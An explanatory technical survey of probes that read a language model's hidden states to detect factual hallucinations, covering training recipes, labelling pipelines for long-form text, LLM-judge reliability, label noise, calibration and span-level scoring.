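# Transferring hallucination probes from short-answer questions to claims in long-form generation

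## What is a hallucination probe, and how does a long text differ from a short answer?

A hallucination probe is a small classifier attached to a large language model. It takes the numbers that the model computes internally while writing and estimates whether a piece of the text is factually wrong. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little computation, whereas checking a text against the web can take several searches and calls to a second model for each fact. Researchers have mostly trained probes on short factual questions, because an answer key makes the responses easy to label. But people often ask language models for biographies, case summaries or medical advice, and the replies run to several paragraphs that mix true and false statements. If a probe trained on short answers also worked on these replies, it could help detect errors in them with little extra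 computation or labeling.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found 31 different frameworks for "hallucination". In the older meaning, which comes from tasks such as summarisation, a hallucination is content that the source document does not support. By that definition, a summary that adds a true fact missing from the article contains a hallucination, as Azaria and Mitchell (2023) point out, but a summary that faithfully copies the article's mistake does not. Here, a hallucination is a statement that is factually false, whether or not a source document supports it. Azaria and Mitchell use this definition, as does *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), the study that most directly tests the move from short answers to long texts. Orgad and colleagues also count bias and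 faulty reasoning as hallucinations, so only their results on factual questions are relevant here.

### From hidden state to score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and generates them one at a time. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called its hidden state at that layer. The two models that Azaria and Mitchell used, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, have 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A hidden state can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the one at the last word of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence and everything before it.

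The simplest probe, and still the usual one, is linear:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state of one token at one layer, w is a list of weights with the same length as h, and b is a single number, the intercept. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is the probe's score for whether the item is hallucinated. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, training fits 4,097 values.

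Training uses the logistic loss, also known as binary cross-entropy. With y = 1 for a hallucinated item and y = 0 for a correct one, the loss on a single item is

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, h = (2, −1), and the probe currently has w = (0.5, −1) and b = −0.5. Then w·h + b = 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and p = 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if the answer was wrong and 1.70 if it was right.

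The slope of the loss is (p − y)h for the weights and p − y for the intercept, which in the second case gives (1.64, −0.82) and 0.82. One training step of size 0.1 in the opposite direction changes w to (0.34, −0.92) and b to −0.58, and the score for the same hidden state falls from 0.82 to 0.73. Training repeats this step over the whole training set until the loss stops falling, without changing the language model.

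### The short-answer recipe

Everything else in the training of a short-answer probe is a matter of collecting pairs of h and y:

1. Ask the model a question that has a known answer, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", and keep whatever it replies. TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with an answer key, is the common source.
2. Record the hidden state at a chosen layer and a chosen token, usually at or near the end of the answer.
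3. Grade the reply against the key. A wrong answer gets y = 1, a right one y = 0.
4. Fit w and b to the pairs, choose the best layer on a validation set, and measure performance on questions that played no part in the fitting.

The labels belong to one particular model, since another model would get different questions wrong. Orgad and colleagues also throw out refusals.

Azaria and Mitchell's paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, was an early source of the idea, though its method differs from the recipe in two ways. They used a small neural network with three hidden layers instead of a linear probe, and they trained it on statements that the model read. They built 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly by filling templates from tables ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", or 34 for the false version). They trained the classifier on five topics and tested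 it on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. So the signal was not tied to one topic, although all but one of the topics shared the same template style.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained plain logistic regression probes on the hidden states of models answering questions. Their "accuracy probe" follows the recipe above. They compared it with a probe of the same form that predicts whether the model's answers have high or low entropy. To measure entropy, they sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and calculated how widely the answers scattered across the groups. A model that replies Paris every time has lower entropy than one that replies Naples, Rome and Berlin. Training this second probe requires no answer key. They found usable signal at both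 token positions they tried, just before the model begins its answer and at the answer's end.

How well a probe works can depend heavily on which token it reads. Orgad and colleagues let models answer freely, so a reply might run "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", and compared probes at different positions. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, a probe at the last token reached 0.71, while one at the final token of the exact answer ("Hartford" in the example) reached 0.85. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same questions, the gain was much smaller, from 0.81 to 0.83.

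As of 2026, the recipe has changed little. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of internal signal across seven question sets and found that a linear probe on raw hidden states is hard to beat when training and test questions come from the same source. Around 128 to 256 labelled examples were enough for useful performance. The grading has changed, though. The study used an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether an answer matches the key in meaning, and probes trained on its labels ranked answers better than probes trained on labels from word overlap. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) predicts the risk of error before the model has written anything. It keeps the logistic loss but replaces the 0 or 1 label with the share of ten sampled answers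 that were wrong, so y is 0.3 when three of the ten are wrong.

TriviaQA scores are not comparable across papers. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, report an AUROC of about 0.76 for ordinary linear probes on Qwen3 models of three sizes, with answers graded by whether they contain the expected string. Obeso and colleagues report 0.92 and 0.95 for linear probes on two Llama models. But they kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none, which removes the doubtful cases, and they trained their probes on long texts as well. Some of the gap between 0.76 and 0.95 probably comes from the choice of questions and the grading rather than the quality of the probes.

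### One short biography, marked up

The term "long-form" also needs care, because some papers use it for a reply to one question with one thing to grade. The long answers in Kossen and colleagues' experiments are single sentences of about 100 characters, against about 15 for the short ones. Orgad and colleagues also call their free replies long-form. Here, a long text is one with many things to grade, even if it has only four sentences. Suppose a model, asked for a biography of Marie Curie, writes the paragraph in the left-hand column of this table.

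| Sentence | Entity spans | Atomic claims |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. | Warsaw; 1867 | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. Marie Curie was born in 1867. |
| In 1891 she moved to Vienna to study. | 1891; Vienna (false) | Marie Curie moved to another city to study in 1891. Marie Curie moved to Vienna to study (false). |
| There she met Pierre Curie, whom she married in 1895. | Pierre Curie; 1895 | Marie Curie met Pierre Curie in Vienna (false). Marie Curie married Pierre Curie in 1895. |
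| She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. | Nobel Prize in Physics; 1903; Nobel Prize in Chemistry; 1911 | Marie Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. |

She moved to Paris, and met Pierre Curie there. The rest is correct.

An entity span is the run of tokens that names a checkable item, such as a person, a date, a number or a citation. Spans tend to be short. The median was five tokens in the long texts that Obeso and colleagues annotated for one Llama model, and their examples include "43.5 meters", "Fama, 1970" and "Steve Woolgar". An atomic claim is a self-contained sentence that states one fact from the text. *FActScore* (2023) made this unit standard. It scores a long text by the share of its atomic facts that a knowledge source supports, so the paragraph above would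 get 6 out of 8, or 0.75. The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a given fact. It also assumes, as *OpenFActScore* (2025) states, that every fact counts equally, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a wrong count of someone's patents.

The two kinds of marking are closely related. *HalluEntity* (2025), a dataset of biographies written by ChatGPT, derives its entity labels from labelled atomic facts. But the two do not always agree, as in the third sentence. The claim that the Curies met in Vienna is false, yet Pierre Curie is a real person whom Marie did meet. Obeso and colleagues call this a relational error, because the entities are real but the connection between them is wrong. Their instructions tell annotators to judge whether an entity is correct in the context of its sentence, so a strict annotator might mark "Pierre Curie" as false where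 a lenient one would not.

The biography changes the probe's task in several ways compared with the Hartford example. A short answer gets one label, but labeling the whole biography "contains an error" would be true without showing where to look. The probe has to score each of the ten spans, or each of the eight claims.

In a long text, it is also not obvious which hidden state to use. Orgad and colleagues define the exact answer tokens as those whose alteration would change whether the answer is correct, and in practice they use a language model to find them. This works when there is a specific question to answer, but a request such as "write a biography of Marie Curie" doesn't determine which tokens to use. Entity spans have a definite place in the text, while an atomic claim may have no tokens of its own. For example, the words "Marie Curie met Pierre Curie in Vienna" appear nowhere in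 the paragraph.

The word "There" makes the third sentence depend on the second. The third is partly false only because the second is, and a checker who saw only the third sentence could not tell. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) gives this dependence on earlier sentences as a reason why grading long text sentence by sentence can mislead. Probes have a further problem, because the hidden state at "1895" can carry traces of everything before it, including the mistake about Vienna. Azaria and Mitchell, who had recorded activations for each statement separately, noted that in a longer response the activations would mix correct and incorrect information. They suggested subtracting the activations recorded after the previous statement from the current ones and training the probe on the differences as well, but they did not test this.

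The base rate, the share of items that are hallucinated, also differs, and it depends on what one counts. In the biography, 1 in 10 entity spans and 2 in 8 atomic claims are hallucinated. In short-answer data, the experimenter partly controls the base rate. Kossen and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B answered 26% of TriviaQA questions correctly on its own and 78% when it also received a passage containing the answer, so the base rate fell from 74% to 22% with the same model and questions. Obeso and colleagues balanced their TriviaQA set between right and wrong answers, which fixes the base rate at one half regardless of the model's real error rate.

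Finally, labels cost far more for long texts. TriviaQA comes with answers, but there is no answer key for a paragraph a model has just generated. Obeso and colleagues observe that a single sentence can yield tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and model calls to verify. They used a language model with web search to label the claims, and still describe their method as expensive. Srey and colleagues give the cost of labelling long texts as a reason to start from a probe trained on short benchmarks. However, in Obeso and colleagues' tests, probes trained only on short answers ranked the entities in long texts less well than probes trained on long texts.

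### Ranking is not calibration

A probe can fail in two separate ways, and the ten entity spans in the biography can show both. Suppose a probe gives "Vienna" a score of 0.95, four of the correct spans 0.75 each, and the other five 0.65.

The paragraph has one false span and nine true ones, which makes nine pairs of a false and a true span. The false span scores higher in all nine, so the AUROC is 9/9 = 1.0, a perfect ranking. A reader who can check only one span will find the error by checking the one with the highest score.

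Read as probabilities, the same scores are badly off. They add up to 7.2, so they suggest that about seven of the ten spans are hallucinated, when only one is. A user who flags everything above 0.5 will flag the entire paragraph. Calibration is the agreement between scores and frequencies: of the items scored 0.7, about 70% should turn out to be hallucinated. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the items into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed share of hallucinations, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of items. Srey and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, and with those the sum runs:

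- scores from 0.9 to 1.0: one item, average score 0.95, share hallucinated 1, gap 0.05
- scores from 0.7 to 0.8: four items, average score 0.75, share hallucinated 0, gap 0.75
- scores from 0.6 to 0.7: five items, average score 0.65, share hallucinated 0, gap 0.65

ECE = 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.63

A probe can also fail in the opposite way. If it scores every span 0.10, its ECE is a perfect zero, because one span in ten is false, but its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives "Vienna" and "Warsaw" the same score.

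AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A change that raises or lowers all the scores without reordering them, such as a different intercept b, doesn't affect AUROC but can make the calibration much worse. If a probe is fitted on a set where half the items are wrong, its intercept reflects that rate. If nothing else changes, its scores will be too high on texts where one item in ten is wrong.

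Azaria and Mitchell ran into a version of this in 2023, when they took a classifier trained on template sentences and tested it on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself and three human judges had checked on the web. In their scoring, a high value means true, the reverse of the score used here. At layer 28 the AUROC was a fair 0.76, but accuracy with the cut-off at 0.5 was only 64%, because the classifier labelled too many sentences as true. They then used 30% of the sentences to find a better cut-off, about 0.88, and accuracy on the remaining 70% was 71%. The gain came entirely from moving the cut-off, which required labelled examples of the new kind of text.

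## Where do the labels for long texts come from?

Azaria and Mitchell needed labelled examples of the new kind of text even to adjust a probe's cut-off, and training a long-form probe takes thousands of them. Long texts come with no answer key, so researchers have a second language model find the checkable items and grade them. Obeso and colleagues grade entity spans directly in the text. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) grades atomic claims that a helper model has extracted from the text. The choice between spans and claims determines which hidden states a probe can learn from, and what its scores mean depends on how the items are graded.

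### Labelling entities in place

Obeso and colleagues take their questions from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts that ask for factual detail on many topics, and from a larger set of their own, LongFact++. They wrote the new set because LongFact prompts often drew vague and generic answers. It has about ten times as many prompts:

- about 20,000 questions on 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses replicate their DNA (a language model proposed the topics and wrote 20 questions on each)
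- about 1,000 research questions that ask the model to give references throughout its answer
- 500 requests for biographies, with material from *FActScore*
- 500 questions about the facts of landmark US court cases, since models too often refused to answer when asked about less famous ones

Neither set contains answers or labels. To make training data for a given model, Obeso and colleagues go through these steps:

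1. They give the model a prompt that ends with a request for as many specific details as possible, such as names, numbers and dates. They keep one reply of up to 2,048 tokens.
2. They pass the reply to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the company Anthropic, which can search the web. Their instructions ask it to find the people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations in the reply and to copy out the shortest run of words that names each one.
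3. Claude searches for evidence on each entity and labels it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The last two both count as hallucinated.
4. They look for each copied span in the original reply and discard any that they cannot find there.
5. Every token in a hallucinated span gets y = 1. All other tokens get y = 0.

The matching in step 4 guards against hallucinations by the annotator. In an example from Obeso and colleagues, Claude might flag a false figure for an investment by Accel Partners in Facebook when the reply never mentioned Accel Partners. Matching removes such a span because it doesn't appear in the text. Matching can't check whether the labels on the remaining spans are correct.

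Step 3 has a larger effect on what the probe learns. Claude's instructions are to be sceptical of obscure or highly specific claims, and to answer "Insufficient Information" when it cannot confirm one. So if a model correctly names the landlord of a minor chemist, but no web page mentions the landlord, the name gets the same label as an invented one. A probe trained on these labels therefore predicts whether a search would fail to confirm an entity. For well-documented facts, that is nearly the same as predicting whether the entity is false, but for obscure ones it may not be.

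The request for details in step 1 leads a model to make more claims than it can reliably get right. This helps in collecting errors, but it probably makes them more common than in an ordinary reply.

The spans are not always minimal. Nine in ten have 13 tokens or fewer, but some of the longest are whole phrases, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". If the person was never elected, the error is relational and there is no single name to mark, so Claude tends to mark the whole phrase. Obeso and colleagues accept this because it catches errors that a strict list of entity types would miss, though it makes what counts as an entity less clear.

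They labelled 8,000 long replies for each of their two main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 2,000 for each of three others. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, later used the LongFact++ prompts to label text from Gemma 3 12B, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the annotator. Gemini first extracts the checkable spans, then grades them using web search. They train one probe on the extracted spans to locate checkable items, and another on the grades to detect which of those items are hallucinated. They found that splitting the task this way was critical for catching hallucinations reliably.

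### Labelling claims taken out of the text

The pipeline that Han and colleagues use follows the "decompose, then verify" method of *FActScore*:

1. The model writes a text of up to 512 tokens.
2. A helper model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, splits the text into atomic claims. It rewrites each one so that it stands alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name, and drops irrelevant ones.
3. A grader retrieves evidence for each claim and labels it as supported or not supported.
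4. The claim goes through a language model on its own, which yields the hidden state to pair with the label.

The labels come from two graders. One used web search to check the training claims, which came from texts on LongFact topics. The other checked the test claims, which came from biographies, against Wikipedia, as *FActScore* does. This makes the test demanding, but it also changes what the label means. A true claim that appears on the web but not in Wikipedia can be labeled supported in the training set and unsupported in the test set. Some of a probe's apparent failure on the new texts could therefore be due to the difference between graders.

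Han and colleagues put the cost of the web-search grading at about $6.6 per 1,000 claims, two thirds of it for search queries. The cost adds up because long texts contain many claims. The 30 test biographies by Llama 3.1 8B yielded 1,732 claims, or about 58 each, so grading one biography would cost about 38 cents. Grading 8,000 biographies, the number of long replies that Obeso and colleagues labelled per Llama model, would cost about $3,000. Han and colleagues worked with far fewer texts, and their training sets have between 1,508 and 4,469 claims on 25 to 75 topics.

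They also take the grader's labels as correct, so any mistake in retrieval or grading ends up in both the training data and the test data.

### Why a claim loses its place in the text

An entity label applies directly to tokens. In the biography of Marie Curie, "Vienna" is false, so the hidden states at the tokens of "Vienna" get y = 1.

It isn't clear which of the original tokens a claim's label should apply to, because the claim's words may not appear anywhere in the text, as with the Curies' meeting in Vienna.

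Claims also overlap. The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" contains one claim about the place and another about the year, and both use the words "Marie Curie was born in". If the model had written 1868, those five words would belong to both a true claim and a false one, and no single value of y would be right for them. Entity labels avoid this conflict by assigning 0 to "Warsaw" and 1 to "1868".

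Han and colleagues map claims back to the text only to colour it for the reader. The helper model assigns each claim to one unbroken stretch of the text, and a token that two claims share goes to whichever claim the helper found first. This makes the display readable, but token labels made this way would be arbitrary, because the words "Marie Curie was born in" in the example would take the label of whichever of the two claims came first.

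Srey and colleagues keep more of the link between each claim and the original passage. When their helper model extracts a claim, it must also copy the shortest exact quote that the claim came from and give the quote's position in the passage. Quotes may overlap, so a token can still belong to both a true and a false claim.

Obeso and colleagues also chose entities because they want to flag errors while the model is still writing. A probe can score an entity as soon as its last token appears, whereas it can score a claim only after the sentence is finished and a helper model has rewritten it. However, entity labels are poorly suited to relational errors.

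### HalluEntity, an earlier set with human labels

Another method is to start with labeled claims and transfer each label to the matching words in the text. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) built *HalluEntity* this way in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, and Obeso and colleagues took the idea of labeling entities from them. *HalluEntity* starts from 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, for which the *FActScore* project had already published atomic facts with human labels. In one biography, the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia" contains a true fact about the date and a false one about the place, so the date is labeled correct and "Ramos Mejia" is labeled hallucinated.

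Matching facts to words by hand is slow, so Yeh and colleagues gave GPT-4o two hand-annotated biographies as examples, had it do the matching, and then checked and corrected the results themselves. Their corrections make the dataset the closest there is to a human-annotated precedent for the Claude pipeline.

Its "entities" are broader than the entity spans defined earlier. The 157 biographies contain 18,785 of them, about 120 per text, with an average length of 1.63 words. They include phrases like "strategic thinking", and neutral words such as "he" and "on" count as correct. *Enoki* (2026), a detection system tested on the dataset, describes the units as entities, predicates and phrase groups. This broad definition lowers the base rate of hallucination to 15%. The rate is much higher among words that carry facts (36% for numbers and 31% for proper nouns) than among prepositions and similar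 words (12%).

The dataset is small for training probes, and the hidden states of ChatGPT, which wrote the biographies, are not public. A probe would have to use the hidden states of another model as it processes the text. Yeh and colleagues ran the biographies through 17 open models to test scores based largely on the models' word probabilities.

### How short answers get their labels

Labeling short answers also involves choices. Obeso and colleagues use an LLM judge to grade TriviaQA answers against the answer key, and a question is eligible for their balanced set only if all five answers to it are right or all five are wrong.

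The effect of this filter is easy to calculate. Suppose a model gets a certain question right with probability r on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All five are right with probability r⁵ and all five are wrong with probability (1 − r)⁵, so the question survives with probability

r⁵ + (1 − r)⁵

This is 95% for r = 0.99, 17% for r = 0.7, and 6% for r = 0.5. Almost all the borderline questions, which the model answers correctly only some of the time, disappear.

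The filter also changes how often answers are wrong among the questions it keeps. When r = 0.7, the model's answers are wrong 30% of the time, but among such questions that pass the filter, the share of wrong answers is 0.3⁵/(0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), or 1.4%. In general, the filter raises the odds of a wrong answer to the fifth power. Balancing the set afterwards multiplies all the odds by the same factor, so it doesn't undo this effect. A probe that fits such data well will therefore give scores closer to 0 and 1 than the model's real reliability justifies. Its training data also lacks the doubtful cases that are common when a model writes freely.

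The base rate in labelled long texts, unlike the 50% of the balanced set, can be almost anything, depending on the model, the topic, the unit and the grader:

| Dataset | Unit | Source of the labels | Share labelled hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA set of Obeso and colleagues | answer | LLM judge with an answer key | 50%, by construction |
| *HalluEntity* | word or short phrase | human-labelled facts, mapped to the text by GPT-4o | 15% |
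| Test biographies of Han and colleagues | atomic claim | retrieval from Wikipedia | 29% (Llama 3.1 70B) to 67% (Llama 3.2 3B) |
| Long texts of Srey and colleagues | atomic claim | LLM judge | 5% (Gemma 3 12B on books) to 67% (Qwen3-8B on biographies) |

### Word overlap or a judge

Before LLM judges became common, researchers usually graded short answers with a formula. Srey and colleagues tested how much the grading method matters. They had Qwen3-8B answer questions from TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) and PopQA (questions about little-known people and things), then graded the answers with ROUGE, AlignScore and an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. ROUGE measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, and AlignScore is a trained model that scores whether two texts are factually consistent. For both, they used 0.5 as the cutoff between right and wrong answers.

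They also had a person grade 100 answers from each set. The table gives the share of answers on which each method agreed with the person, with Cohen's kappa in brackets. The ROUGE variant shown is ROUGE-L, which matches words that appear in the same order in both texts.

| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 85% (0.68) | 55% (0.23) | 95% (0.76) |
| AlignScore | 87% (0.73) | 60% (0.22) | 95% (0.76) |
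| LLM judge | 98% (0.96) | 94% (0.82) | 97% (0.88) |

Kappa corrects for agreement by luck. If two graders agree on a share a of the items, and would agree on a share c by chance given how often each says "right", then

κ = (a − c)/(1 − c)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On PopQA, ROUGE-L's 95% agreement gives a value of only 0.76, because two graders who marked answers right and wrong at those rates would agree about 80% of the time by chance.

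ROUGE-L and AlignScore are barely usable on SciQ. A variant of ROUGE that counts pairs of words does even worse, with 32% agreement, probably because many correct answers are a single word.

Srey and colleagues compared probes trained on each kind of label, using the same test labels for all of them. Probes trained on the judge's labels had the highest AUROC throughout. The comparison slightly favours these probes because the test labels also came from the judge. But the judge's labels matched the person's on at least 94% of answers, so this probably explains little of the difference.

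The same judge did much worse on long texts. Srey and colleagues compared its labels with human labels on about 100 claims each from texts about people, artworks and books. It tended to call claims true, and it called every book claim true, which gives a kappa of 0. Raw agreement would hide this failure because, by the final labels, between 87% and 95% of the book claims were correct, depending on the model that wrote them. A judge that labels every claim true would match about nine in ten of those labels without finding a single error. For long texts, Srey and colleagues switched to GPT-5.4-Mini, which agreed substantially better with the human labels.

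The answer key probably explains the difference. A judge with a key only has to decide whether two short phrases mean the same thing, while a judge without one has to establish the fact itself. Srey and colleagues supplied reference evidence for only one of their nine groups of long texts, a set of biographies. For the rest, the judge had to rely on its own knowledge. The judge labeled 33% of Qwen3-8B's claims correct in the biographies with evidence and 67% in a second set of biographies without it. The two sets cover different people and use slightly different prompts, so the difference in accuracy may be real. But a judge that accepts plausible claims when it has nothing to check them against would produce the same pattern.

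### How often are the entity labels wrong?

Claude had web search in the pipeline of Obeso and colleagues, which should help with this problem. They checked its labels in three ways.

In the most direct check, a human annotator who could not see Claude's labels researched 50 randomly chosen spans on the web and agreed with Claude on 84%. With only 50 spans, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The check also could not catch errors that Claude overlooked, because it covered only spans that Claude had extracted.

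To test the labelling pipeline, Obeso and colleagues planted errors in texts. They took passages from Wikipedia and had a language model rephrase them as conversation, so that Claude could not recognise the text. They then had a model insert subtle mistakes, such as a wrong date or a quotation given to the wrong person, and recorded where each one was. Across 100 texts, Claude extracted spans containing 729 of the 904 planted errors (80.6%) and labelled all 729 as hallucinated. It missed the other 175 because it never extracted them for checking. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the spans it extracted from unaltered text.

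So the pipeline errs on the side of suspicion. That fits the instructions, which send every unconfirmed entity into the hallucinated group.

The third check was to change the annotator. Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, labelled the same 224 texts by Llama 3.1 8B as Claude Sonnet 4 had, and Obeso and colleagues measured how well two of their probes ranked the entities under each set of labels:

| Probe on | AUROC with Sonnet's labels | AUROC with Opus's labels |
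|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.910 | 0.923 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.933 | 0.941 |

They conclude that the labels do not depend much on the annotator. The small rise with Opus's labels would make sense if they contain fewer mistakes. But the check is indirect, since it compares the probes' results rather than the labels. The two annotators also come from the same company and had the same task. If both tend to flag true facts that are hard to find on the web, the comparison would not show it.

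### What the errors do to a probe's scores

The figures from the planted errors make it possible to work out how wrong labels would affect calibration. Consider an extracted entity whose true probability of being false, given its hidden state, is p. If it is false, the pipeline labels it as hallucinated every time. If it is correct, the pipeline still labels it as hallucinated with probability 0.158. The total probability of a "hallucinated" label is therefore

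q = p + 0.158(1 − p)

Training with the logistic loss pulls a probe's scores towards the observed frequency of the label, so a probe that fits the labels perfectly will output q rather than the true risk p. An entity with a true risk of 50% gets a score of 58%, one with a true risk of 10% gets 24%, and one that is certainly correct still gets 16%. The distortion is largest for low-risk entities, which are the majority in a mostly correct text. In the Curie biography, with one false span in ten, the scores would add up to 1 + 9 × 0.158, or about 2.4 expected errors.

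This fault is hard to detect using only the pipeline's own scores and labels. The scores keep their order, because q rises whenever p does, so a reader who checks the highest scores first loses nothing. If the test labels come from the same annotator, they contain the same excess flags, and the probe would look perfectly calibrated when measured by expected calibration error. In principle, calculating p = (q − 0.158)/0.842 would undo the distortion.

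That correction would be risky in practice because the 15.8% comes from rephrased Wikipedia passages, which Obeso and colleagues warn are probably easier to verify than what models write on their own. Correct but poorly documented facts are rarer in these passages, so the rate of wrong flags on real output could be higher.

The formula also assumes that the wrong flags fall on correct entities at random, which the AUROC values above give some reason to doubt. Suppose that 30% of the extracted entities are false. Wrong flags on the other 70% add 0.7 × 0.158, or 11%, so 41% are labeled "hallucinated", and about 27% of those are correct. If these wrongly flagged entities were a random sample of the correct ones, even a perfect probe would rank them above the remaining correct entities only half the time. Its measured AUROC would be 1 − 0.27/2, or 0.87, whereas the probe on Llama 3.3 70B reached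 0.93.

If the wrong flags were random at this rate, 0.93 would be possible only if at least half of the extracted entities were false. Otherwise, either the pipeline flags fewer correct entities in real text than in the planted test, or the wrong flags follow a pattern that the probe has learned. The obvious candidate is obscurity, in which case the scores would be about right for famous facts but much too high for true but obscure ones.

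The 175 planted errors that Claude never extracted have no span or label, so they don't enter the formula for q. They also don't count towards the AUROC or the calibration error, which cover only extracted spans. Training treats their tokens as ordinary correct text, but Obeso and colleagues give tokens inside a labelled span ten times the weight of those outside, which limits the harm.

The missed errors do change the base rate. Suppose a text has 100 entities, ten of them false, and Claude extracts eight of the ten. If it also extracts all 90 correct ones, the false share among the extracted spans is 8 in 98, or 8%. If it skips half of the correct ones as not worth checking, the share is 8 in 53, or 15%. The true share in the text is 10% in both cases.

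## How is a single entity or claim in a long text scored?

A label covers a whole entity or claim, but a probe produces a separate score for every token. If a model writes that someone was "born in 2002", the probe gives several scores for one date. An atomic claim may have no tokens of its own in the text. Obeso and colleagues use the highest token score in an entity as the entity's score. Prasad and colleagues train one probe to find entities and another to score each of them as a whole. Han and colleagues feed each rewritten claim back into a language model and score the claim's last token.

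### Taking the highest score in a span

Obeso and colleagues run a linear probe on every token, at a layer about 95% of the way through the model (layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B). If pᵢ is the probe's score for token i, the score of an entity span s is

score(s) = max pᵢ, over all tokens i in s

This rule, which they call span-max, suits errors that sit in one or two tokens. Suppose the year in "born in 2002" should be 2001, and a probe gives the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.90. The average of about 0.33 would hide the error, while the maximum is 0.90.

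*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares the maximum with the average on whole replies to LongFact prompts instead of single spans. The maximum gave the higher AUROC in all six conditions. For one model, Mistral-Nemo, the gap grew from 0.08 with replies of up to 256 tokens to 0.12 with replies of up to 1,024. This makes sense if a few tokens contain most of the signal, because a longer reply adds more ordinary tokens to the average.

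Span-max also affects training. The simplest approach would give every token in a hallucinated span the label 1, but then "born" and "in" would count as hallucinated although nothing is wrong with them. In front of a correct date, the same two words would have the label 0. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two kinds of loss:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

BCE is the logistic loss for a single item. The sum over i covers every token in the text, and the sum over s covers the labelled spans. The number ω, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two sums.

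With the scores above, the four tokens have token-wise losses of 2.30, 2.30, 1.61 and 0.11. Nearly all of the total comes from tokens that contain no mistake, so training would keep pushing their scores up. The span-max loss is only 0.11, because one high score is enough for a hallucinated span. If the date had been correct, the span-max loss would be 2.30, and training would push down whichever token had the highest score, starting with "02", until all four scores were low.

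The weight wᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a span and 1 for the rest. Suppose a reply has 2,000 tokens, 200 of them inside spans. Without the weights, the 1,800 ordinary tokens would dominate the token-wise sum, and a probe could do well on it by giving every token a low score. With the weights, the 200 span tokens have a total weight of 2,000, compared with 1,800 for the ordinary tokens.

Obeso and colleagues raise ω gradually from 0 to 1 during training because the maximum depends on only one token at a time. The probe's weights are arbitrary at the start, so the highest-scoring token in "born in 2002" might be "born". Span-max alone would then raise the score of "born" further and teach the probe nothing about "02". The token-wise loss trains on all the tokens at once, which makes the early steps more stable. Later, the span-max loss lets the probe concentrate on the tokens that carry the signal.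 Once ω reaches 1, tokens outside the spans no longer affect the loss, so low scores on ordinary words depend on what the probe learned earlier.

Because the scores arrive token by token, a system can react while the model is still writing. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They stopped Llama 3.3 70B whenever a token scored above 0.5 and had it decline to answer. Accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 28% to 50%. But the model attempted only 19% of the questions, down from 76%, so the share of all questions it got right fell from about 21% to 10%.

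### Longer spans have more chances to score high

The maximum tends to rise with the number of tokens, even when nothing is wrong. Suppose every token in a correct span has a 5% chance of scoring above some threshold, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n tokens does so is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Tokens in the span | Chance that span-max exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
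| 5 (the median in Obeso and colleagues' data) | 23% |
| 13 (the 90th percentile) | 49% |

In this example, a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate on single tokens would wrongly flag almost a quarter of correct spans of median length and half of the longer ones.

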